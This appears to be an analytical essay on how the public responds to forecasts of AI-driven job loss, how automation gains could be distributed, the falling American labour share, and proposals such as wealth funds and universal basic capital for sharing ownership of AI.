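In Menon and Zhang's study of forecasts that AI could replace workers, the forecast date made little difference to readers' responses. Only the 2060 version raised worry significantly above the control group's level, although the 2026 version should have worried people most if nearness itself caused alarm. The study's abstract, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Across the three forecasts combined, readers were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group was, but they didn't want different policies.

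Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. This is reasonable, since people given the 2026 version were expected to believe that AI could replace nurses in less than three years. But finding a significant effect for one forecast and not for the other two doesn't show that the first worried people more. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of around 0.16 standard deviations four times out of five (2.8 × √(2/610)). The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect of nearness, though probably not a large one.

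A more serious problem is that the forecasts hardly changed what people believed. Respondents who read one expected automation only a little sooner, if at all, and Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about it "stubborn". So the experiment is weak evidence of what people would want if they became convinced that automation was near. It is better evidence about announcements of near dates, which the heads of AI companies have been making for several years and which apparently do little on their own to change people's minds.

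Research on climate change has produced a similar puzzle. People who feel the problem is close tend to be more concerned about it, but attempts to make it feel closer have had inconsistent results.

Some evidence from campaign research points the other way. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of human extinction had the least. This could mean that people care more about near harms than remote ones. However, losing a job and human extinction differ in much more than how soon they might happen, and many people find extinction unpleasant to think about however far off it is.

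### Hopeful and gloomy statements

Politicians usually say what AI will do to the economy and what they intend to do about it, rather than only giving a date. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested statements of this kind, each attributed to a fictitious politician, on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The hopeful statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the gloomy one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement.

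In the control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The gloomy statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The hopeful statement lowered support by 2.6 points, but this result is fragile because it was not statistically significant at the 5% level in a simpler test without statistical adjustments (p = 0.095).

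The statements had a larger effect on the reasons people gave. The pessimistic statement increased the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.9. The pessimistic statement had more effect even though 37% of answers were already pessimistic and 11% optimistic when Battiston and colleagues asked an open question about AI and jobs before the statements.

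About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The hopeful and balanced statements each reduced willingness by around three points, while the gloomy one had no clear effect. Only about 3% of all respondents actually signed a petition online. Of those who signed, just over half chose the balanced petition and 12% the optimistic one.

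The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether nearness matters. It varied the mood of the message but not how soon the change would come. The hopeful politician also promised new jobs, so participants could not accept or reject a comfortable life without one. The experiment does show that a single statement can change people's opinions for the length of a survey but not for two months, though years of headlines might have a greater effect.

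Information can also reduce concern. Americans and Germans became less worried about automation after Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave them scientific findings about its likely effects on the labour market. The findings shifted the policies people wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

### Watching AI do the work

In an unpublished paper, *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. The videos presumably increased support for restrictions. If so, seeing AI do a core part of their work made workers more inclined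 to slow it down, but no more inclined to share out what it produced.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that people turn against automation once it becomes believable. But workers who watch such a video learn both that AI is capable and that their own job is exposed to it. They might be reacting to the threat to their job, as they might to a cheap foreign competitor, rather than to a future of abundance coming closer.

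Using AI seems to have a different effect from watching it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had 1,041 working-age British adults do tasks, some with the help of generative AI. The people who used it felt no more at risk than the others and viewed the technology more favourably, yet they also gave more support to progressive social policy. This result challenges the common assumption that people want more social protection because they feel threatened.

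One possible reason for the difference is that someone using AI as a tool is still in charge of the work, unlike someone watching the video. Consistent with this, American workers who use generative AI mainly for writing tend to be less afraid of losing their jobs than those who use it for the technical core of their work, though this is only a correlation.

### Better machines, more acceptance

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of jobs drawn from 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), reports 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation. Respondents rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the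 job better than people and at lower cost.

The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with superior AI. Acceptance rose most readily for work such as data entry, clerical jobs and transport planning. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because people thought it wrong in principle to give the work to a machine.

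Respondents who imagined a machine that could certainly do the job were more willing to let it do so. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if plausibility put people off. There was a hint of the same pattern in Pew's 2017 survey, where people who had heard a lot about automation were more enthusiastic about it, though no less worried.

The rise from 30% to 58% is limited evidence of a change in what people want. Friis and Riley described the benefits as better work at a lower price, which a customer would notice, and most of the ten jobs each respondent rated must have been other people's. Respondents also rated each job twice in a fixed order, and some may have guessed that the second rating was supposed to be higher. A person can also favour automating data entry without wanting a society in which nobody has a job. Even with superior AI, the public did not support automating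 42% of occupations.

These experiments mostly count against the claim that plausibility itself reduced the appeal of abundance. An earlier date didn't reliably increase worry, and better machines increased acceptance. Only the videos of workers' own tasks support the claim, and a personal threat explains that result at least as well. Such a threat doesn't necessarily make life without a job less attractive either, since workers who feel threatened by AI tend to accept a lower guaranteed payment in place of their wage.

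### Whether people believe the forecasts now

Menon and Zhang, like Battiston and colleagues, collected their data in 2024, before the more negative polls of 2026. If people dismissed near dates then but believe them now, the same experiments might produce different results. The evidence on what people initially believed is contradictory.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) draws on American surveys from 2021 to 2023, in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away and had been getting shorter. If the typical American expected general AI by about 2025, then 2026 can hardly have seemed too soon. This weakens the suggestion that readers found the early date unbelievable. Swedes gave much longer forecasts. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, if it came at all, and that roughly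 a third expected mass unemployment.

National outlook may explain some of this gap, but the wording probably explains more. The Swedish question was about computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. "Artificial general intelligence" is a vaguer phrase, and some Americans may have taken it to mean a somewhat better chatbot.

People can also expect powerful AI soon without expecting to lose their own job to it, which may be why workers' concern in Quinnipiac's polls stayed flat from 2023 to 2025. In the first half of 2026, the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, roughly the actual risk of losing a job for any reason in that time. This question differs too much from Quinnipiac's to show a trend. But a worker who sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job to AI by 2028 would probably find a forecast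 for 2028 less far-fetched than the 2026 forecast may have seemed in March 2024.

Newer experiments mostly focus on personal exposure rather than dates. Shen (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI's Influence on Employment*, registered an experiment in which people in China are told how exposed particular jobs are to language models, then asked about basic income and other policies. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, tests what happens when people learn that they have misjudged the risk to their own job. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers videos about either AI's productivity benefits or its potential to displace workers.

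These designs can show how people respond to a threat to their jobs. To find out whether abundance loses its appeal as it gets closer, researchers would have to vary the date and tell participants what they would live on once their jobs were gone. Menon and Zhang's forecasts left out this second detail, as did Pew's 2017 robot scenario.

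## Who would receive the gains

Whenever paid work disappears, the people who did it will need another income. A household's income comes from wages, any capital it owns (as profits, dividends, interest and rent) and transfers such as pensions and benefits. If machines take over its paid work, only capital income and transfers are left, and a household without capital depends on what a government decides to pay.

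One explanation for the weak appeal of post-work abundance is that people expect the gains from automation to go mainly to owners, executives or other insiders instead of the public, an outcome called distributional capture. People can fear this even if they believe everything Musk and Altman predict about production.

### How most households can lose while output doubles

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), a standard account of automation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, with people doing 60 and machines doing 40. Workers then receive 60% of all income, a percentage called the labour share. If machines take over another 35 tasks, the labour share falls to 25%, and the other 75% goes to whoever owns the machines, land and other capital.

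Suppose the new machines also double output, from 100 to 200. Total wages fall from 60 (60% of 100) to 50 (25% of 200), while capital income rises from 40 to 150. These figures measure real goods and services, so they already account for any lower prices.

How many households lose income from automation depends on who owns the capital. Suppose ten households share the work equally and one of them owns all the capital. Before automation, nine households have incomes of 6 each and the owner has 46. Afterwards, the nine have 5 each and the owner has 155. Total output has doubled, but nine of the ten households have lost a sixth of their income. If all ten had owned equal shares of the capital, the same machines would have raised every household's income from 10 to 20.

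A transfer can change the result without changing ownership. The table shows transfers of two sizes. In each case, the government taxes capital income and divides the revenue equally among all ten households.

| | Before automation | After, no transfer | After, transfer of 5% of output | After, transfer of 35% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
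| Total transfer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Income of each household without capital | 6 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Income of the household that owns the capital | 46 | 155 | 146 | 92 |

The smaller transfer restores what the nine households lost. The larger one raises workers' combined wages and transfers to 120, their original 60% share of the doubled output, while the owner's income still doubles. For comparison, Social Security, the American public pension system, costs about 5% of national output. American governments at all levels collect roughly a quarter of national output in tax, so the larger transfer would need a much bigger state.

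The larger transfer is also harder to finance than it looks from the table, because owners have to spend some capital income on replacing worn-out machines. If a third of the 150 goes on replacements, owners have 100 left. The smaller transfer takes 10% of that, but the larger one takes 70%, which might discourage people from building machines or lead them to build abroad.

These difficulties hardly affect the smaller transfer. In the example, capital income rises by 110, and requiring the owner to give workers 10 of it would keep them from ending up poorer. The dispute is therefore more about whether a society would compensate workers than whether it could afford to. The exception is a country where foreign-owned machines replace workers, because its government may be unable to tax the gains.

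Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, argues that the division of the gains matters for happiness as well as fairness. Her research with Justin Wolfers found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so the same percentage increase adds about the same satisfaction for rich and poor. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson concludes that growth adds little to average satisfaction if it goes to people who are already rich.

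By this rule, average satisfaction among the ten households falls slightly without a transfer, even though output has doubled. The log of income falls by 0.18 for each of the nine households (ln 5/6) and rises by 1.21 for the owner (ln 155/46), an average change of about −0.04. If every household's income had doubled, the average change would have been +0.69 (ln 2). The rule comes from comparisons of people and countries today, and it may not hold for incomes far outside that range.

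### When automation raises wages

When the labour share falls from 60% to 25%, as in the example, total wages fall only if output ends up at less than 2.4 times its original level (60 ÷ 25). If output had tripled, wages would have risen from 60 to 75. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but hardly more productive than the worker was. Very productive machines raise average income, and people spend some of the extra money on things that still need human labour.

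Enormous abundance is hard to reconcile with falling wages. If output grew tenfold while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by about two-thirds. For wages to collapse in an economy that rich, people would have to lose nearly all tasks, including any that customers prefer a human to do. But post-work abundance would involve that loss, and if labour's share reached zero, wages would be zero however much output grew.

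New tasks have offset automation in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for American labour by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss from automation grew to 0.70% a year, while the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. The economists infer these effects from changes in the labour share within industries rather than observing tasks directly. David Autor and colleagues used job titles to measure new work, and their paper *New Frontiers* (2024) found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940.

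New tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Tractors replaced farm labor but could not do jobs such as radiography, so people who left farming, or their children, could find other work. An AI that can learn a new occupation as quickly as a person could take over the new tasks too. The record since 1940 is therefore good evidence about machines that replace some human abilities, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace nearly all of them.

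Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered that more extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). When a technology increases total output, the winners can always compensate the losers and still be better off. If compensation is too costly or nobody arranges it, workers can be worse off and have good reason to resist a technology that makes their country richer. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments could raise at least some of the money without discouraging production. Falling wages give the owners of existing capital and land a windfall, and taxing that windfall or land does not reduce the amount of either.

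Korinek and Stiglitz thus support both sides of the argument. Theory gives no reason to think AI must impoverish workers, but it doesn't guarantee that markets will protect them.

### How past gains spread

Early industrial Britain partly resembled the example. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009). From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Unlike in the example, average wages did not fall in the earlier period, but workers received little of what the new machines produced. As Stevenson puts it, the median person born when the technology was taking off had finished working before the gains reached people like them.

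A worker who knew this history could believe that automation would enrich her great-grandchildren and still oppose it. Whether the later recovery would happen again depends on what caused it. Allen attributes it mainly to capital accumulation, which eventually caught up with the new technology and made workers more productive. More capital would not have that effect if extra machines no longer needed workers. Stevenson puts more weight on institutions, such as Britain's factory laws from 1833 onwards and the spread of high schools in the United States. Governments could in principle build new institutions for AI, though the British ones took decades.

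The American record since the Second World War is more encouraging. Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so an hour of work now produces about five times as much (1.021⁷⁹ ≈ 5.2). Even after the fall in the labour share, average hourly pay buys more than four times as much of that output as it did in 1947.

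Some groups suffered absolute losses that don't show in the average, though. In a 2022 paper on wage inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo noted that American men without a high-school degree earned about 15% less in real terms than in 1980. They attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since then to the automation of tasks that particular groups of workers used to do. Economic growth over the same period could have paid for transfers worth many times what these men lost.

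Cheaper and better goods have spread the gains from innovation further than wages alone. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers received most of the rest. If AI companies face as much competition, their customers will also receive most of the benefit, and the companies' share prices will be a poor guide to who gains.

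The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, relies on the same history in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It asks how living could become more affordable without higher productivity, which eliminates some jobs and lowers prices. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that owners automatically keep whatever a machine saves. But Nordhaus's consumers had wages to spend. A household that loses five-sixths of its income needs average prices to fall by five-sixths to buy what it did before, and rent may not fall at all, because machines cannot make more land where people want to live.

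### The falling American labour share

The American labour share stayed near 63% for most of the postwar period, then began a long decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve also dates the decline to 2001, after decades between 60% and 65%, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947.

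A broader measure is also at a record low. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The 49.6% differs from the 52.8% because it covers employees in the whole economy, while the 52.8% covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the labour of the self-employed.

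A fall from 63% to 52.8% is much smaller than the one in the worked example. Output had to grow by only 19% to make up for it (63 ÷ 52.8 ≈ 1.19), and output per hour alone has grown by more than a third since the end of 2007. So workers as a group receive more than they did before, even though their share is smaller.

The most recent year looks worse. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, output per hour rose by 2.2% while real hourly pay fell by 0.1%. Most of this gap of 2.3 percentage points came from the labour share, which fell by 1.8% of its earlier level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The other half a point arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices businesses received for their output. One year is a short record, and consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 6% in its last quarter, which would have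 reduced real pay with or without AI.

It is not clear how much of the decline AI has caused. AI can't have started it, because it began two decades before ChatGPT. Liberty Street Economics found that the labour share fell by 1.6 percentage points after the pandemic, much as it did in recoveries before 2000. The decline came from lower labour shares within industries rather than from a shift of activity towards industries that employ few people. Automation would have that effect, but so would a few dominant companies charging higher prices, or workers losing bargaining power, the explanation Axios emphasises. An economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, quoted in S&P Global (2026), gives AI a larger role and says that the returns on companies' AI investment go largely to shareholders.

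In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long of ITIF disputes the conclusion that shareholders receive whatever workers lose. She compared how much different kinds of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026, without adjusting for inflation. Dividends and interest grew by 52%, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Taxes on production and imports, which go to governments, grew by 87%, and rental income grew by 92%. Much of that rental income is rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves.

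Long is right that the labour share is an incomplete measure of how households are doing, and homes are more widely owned than shares. But the profit figures are less reassuring than Long suggests. After-tax profits grew by 113%, and the part that companies kept for investment grew by 168%. Those retained profits still belong to shareholders and normally raise the value of their shares. Shareholders therefore took more of their gains in share value and less in cash, so slow dividend growth doesn't show that they missed out.

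### Who people expect to benefit

The clearest evidence of who the public expects to gain from AI is in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one. Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as "a liberal group", commissioned it. Asked who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work, 51% chose business owners and executives (16% "only" and 35% "mostly"). Another 27% expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 14% thought nobody would benefit, and only 6% expected the benefits to go mostly or entirely to workers.

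Groundwork has an interest in this result because it campaigns against corporate power, and its spokesman told Semafor that a public stake in AI firms could be part of a solution. But the question was neutral, the answer choices were evenly spread between the extremes, and Ipsos drew its panel at random from American addresses. The bigger limitation is that the question asked who would benefit but not who would lose. Someone who expects owners to get most of the gains may still expect to gain a little herself.

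Respondents were fairly calm about their own work. Only 6% of those with jobs thought AI would replace them, 34% thought it would improve their job, and another 34% expected no effect. When Ipsos asked about the whole economy, 67% said AI would make the worker's experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and 30% said AI would make that experience better. Each option combined several claims, so the 67% includes people who feared only the extra pressure. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners.

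The news outlet Axios and the polling firm CivicScience found a similar division between the economy and jobs in their own index, based on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, while negative answers exceeded positive ones by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Growth was the only one of six measures with a positive score.

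Berkowitz reads this as a gap between the effects people expect AI to have on society and on them personally. But both questions were about the whole country, so the gap is better evidence that people believe AI will increase production and doubt that wages will give them a share of it. It doesn't show that they expect nothing to replace those wages, because the index has no question about transfers or ownership.

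On 10 March, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how far they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who said that AI would create "economic productivity that benefits everyone". *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, the firm's presentation of the results, reports that 56% distrusted the statement, including 22% who distrusted it completely. Another 36% trusted it at least somewhat, including 6% who trusted it completely. The presentation names no client, but its original file name, which appears in a footnote to the Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, suggests that the firm prepared it in March 2026 for the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots.

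People may have been judging the leaders as much as the statement. Blue Rose also asked about the same leaders' assurance that AI would not cause widespread job losses, which 26% trusted and 67% distrusted. The speakers were the same, so the difference between the answers must come from the statements. Most Americans believe neither, but they evidently find it easier to believe that everyone will share in the gains than that most jobs are safe.

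The presentation's best-known figure is that 64% think things in America are "rigged for the elite", while 26% think they are mostly fair for everyone. That question came from a separate survey of 6,265 people in December 2025 and did not mention AI. Among supporters of Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, 88% agreed that things are rigged, compared with 41% of Donald Trump's supporters. Blue Rose concludes that voters see AI as a new way for a rigged system to "stack the deck against them". Its figures are consistent with this, but it did not test whether the people who called the country rigged also distrusted promises about AI.

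ITIF calls the whole presentation "a Democratic Party messaging document", and the last part supports that description, since it compares how much different videos increase support for Democrats. ITIF also objects to questions that make people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, as if a policy could not do both. Another reason for caution is that mentioning AI seems to have raised concern by itself. In March, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. The second figure should have been at least as high, since losing a job for any reason includes losing it to AI.

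These faults affect the exact percentages more than the general finding. Nonpartisan pollsters, including Pew in 2017 and ABC News in October 2026, have found much the same expectation. No pollster has tested whether distrust causes people to dislike a future without work. Such a test would require offering some respondents a guaranteed share of the gains.

Many Americans would depend on such a guarantee. In Blue Rose's December survey, 28% said they owned stocks or bonds, and 38% said they had a retirement or investment account.

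## Who would own the machines

People who own no shares and earn no wage have to live on money that somebody else agrees to pay. In January 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated a roughly one in three chance that AI would push wages below subsistence within 20 years. He added that people could still live well on dividends, government welfare or charity. Even if all three paid the same amount, a shareholder would own something she could sell, a welfare recipient could vote against a government that cut the benefit, and someone living on charity could only hope that the donor stayed generous.

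Even people who expect a comfortable share of post-work abundance have a reason to dislike it. They would depend on whoever controlled their income, and they could no longer bargain by withholding their work. They would be most vulnerable if a few people or firms owned the machines, models and computing power that produced most income.

### Why work gives people bargaining power

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives two reasons why governments and companies spend money on ordinary people. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can remove or threaten those in charge, by voting or by revolt. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes gains from good schools and courts, because these make citizens more productive. Companies that compete for skilled staff pay high salaries, and some in Silicon Valley also do their employees' laundry.

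AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason to invest in people. If a government collected most of its revenue from AI companies, educating a child would no longer raise the government's future income, and a company run by machines would have no staff to attract. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that leaves many oil and mineral states with poor populations. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies as oil states rely on oil, their governments would have less need for working taxpayers.

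*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without human workers, officials and soldiers. A strike works because it stops production, so a union has nothing to withhold if machines keep running without its members. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less as governments came to need their citizens less. This could happen without anyone seizing power, if each employer and ministry replaced people wherever machines did the job better.

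### Pensioners, voters and oil states

Pensioners are a counterexample, because they cannot strike, yet in rich democracies few people have a more secure income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would extend the same security to everyone. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. The rich would presumably have stopped this if they could, but progressive taxes survive and social programmes are typically the largest items in government budgets. Barnett and colleagues also point to child labour, which families and then lawmakers gave up once machines had made them rich enough to do without it. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

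The growth of social spending fits both sides' theories. The governments that raised this spending were getting richer, as Barnett and colleagues stress, but they also needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners may owe some of their security to workers, because most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

Other people who live on transfers have done worse. In 1996 the United States ended the federal entitlement to cash aid for poor families and replaced it with a fixed grant to the states. Congress has never raised the grant in line with inflation, and it has lost about half its value. Poor single parents are a small group, and many voters think they ought to have jobs. If nobody had a job, almost every voter would depend on transfers, and a government that cut them would offend nearly the whole electorate.

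This is the best reason to expect voters to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could, for instance, forbid AI in critical sectors or limit the size of an AI-run company until it was shown to be trustworthy. Drago and Laine also rely on democracy, which they think is probably necessary for breaking the curse. But they and the paper differ over how long voting would remain effective once a government no longer needed people to staff its army, police and civil service.

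Oil states offer a more direct test, because their governments can do without much of their citizens' work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource revenues of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear for their own survival. The Intelligence Curse cites their comparison but argues that a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear.

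The analogy with oil is easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI companies on the tokens their models process, uses the analogy to argue that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. But it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong, as Oman's record on child deaths suggests. The oil states do show that rulers who don't need their people's work may treat them well or badly, and that the people often have little say in how they are treated.

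Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate the good outcome. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 and receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, while migrants are ineligible for most benefits. The analogy puts humanity in the place of the citizens and AI in the place of the migrants. But the Qatari state decides who is a citizen, and people in a country with no AI industry could not count on being included among the beneficiaries.

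Norway is more encouraging for voters in rich democracies. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway has never had to rely on democracy alone to keep its government accountable to them.

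*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that humans in general could lose control, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, points out that people would still own the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to humans. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will end up with everything, but it does little for people without capital. The notes also accept that economic power would become much more concentrated among humans.

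### Proposals to share the ownership

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine doubt that any payment arranged by government would last if its recipients had no power of their own. They would rather spread AI tools widely, so that people keep earning for as long as possible and have "owned rather than borrowed power". For when most people can't earn, they suggest a sovereign wealth fund that would hold public stakes in highly automated companies and be required to pay citizens a set percentage.

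AI companies have proposed something similar. In April 2026, OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which includes a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out together how to fund it, and did not name a target size or say who would run it, though these decisions would determine how much ownership moved.

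Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) offered ideas for further study, not recommendations. For moderate disruption, it suggested help for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or AI output. For rapid change, it suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further with *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work*, which has three levels of response. Fortune (2026) reported that they correspond to unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" rate, when the actual rate was 4.3%. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, capital accounts and wage insurance come first, followed by broader unemployment insurance. Payments resembling a basic income are reserved for the highest level. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists wealth funds and shared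 equity as other possibilities at that level, and the company admits that it is less certain of the right answers.

Waiting makes sense if mass unemployment might never come. But if Drago and Laine are right, workers would have the least leverage when they most needed the payments. Capital accounts, which Anthropic would start early, partly avoid this problem because people would already own the assets.

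Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects to the companies drafting the bargain, likening their proposals to a settlement offer that one side makes before negotiations begin. Major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and the populist politician Huey Long. That history is another reason to bargain early, because workers can't put pressure on a factory by striking if it no longer needs them.

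Some politicians have their own versions. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan for a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public a "direct ownership stake" in the AI giants, according to a headline in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI dividend, which is any regular payment to citizens out of the income from AI. The money can come from shares the public owns or from a tax on privately owned companies, though a tax gives the public an income without an asset. Free Systems considered Bores's overall programme much less extreme than the ideas OpenAI and Anthropic had floated.

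Universal basic capital gives assets to each person instead of to a fund. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider this and a basic income funded by taxes on capital the two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Capital is now far more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, they report 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of public company shares.

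| Policy | Who owns the assets | What citizens receive | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income or AI dividend paid from taxes | Private owners | A regular payment | Legislators cut the payment |
| Public wealth fund | The state, on behalf of all citizens | A payment or public services | Legislators divert the returns, or the investments fail |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Shares and the income from them | They sell the shares, or the companies fail |

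People who are given individual shares can quickly lose them, as happened in Russia. In 1992 its government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money or did not know what the vouchers were worth, and a few buyers built up large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would make the shares more like a pension that the state controls.

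Which assets people own also matters. Growiec and colleagues reason that AI software is easy to copy, but every copy needs a computer or a robot to run on. Once software can do all essential tasks, hardware becomes the scarce input, and in their model its share of all income rises towards 100%. They assume aligned AI, which reliably pursues the goals and limits intended for it. If they are right, a fund that held only the companies that write the software could miss most of the gains. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, drew a parallel with English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. A diversified fund like OpenAI's is safer in this respect than one limited to AI companies.

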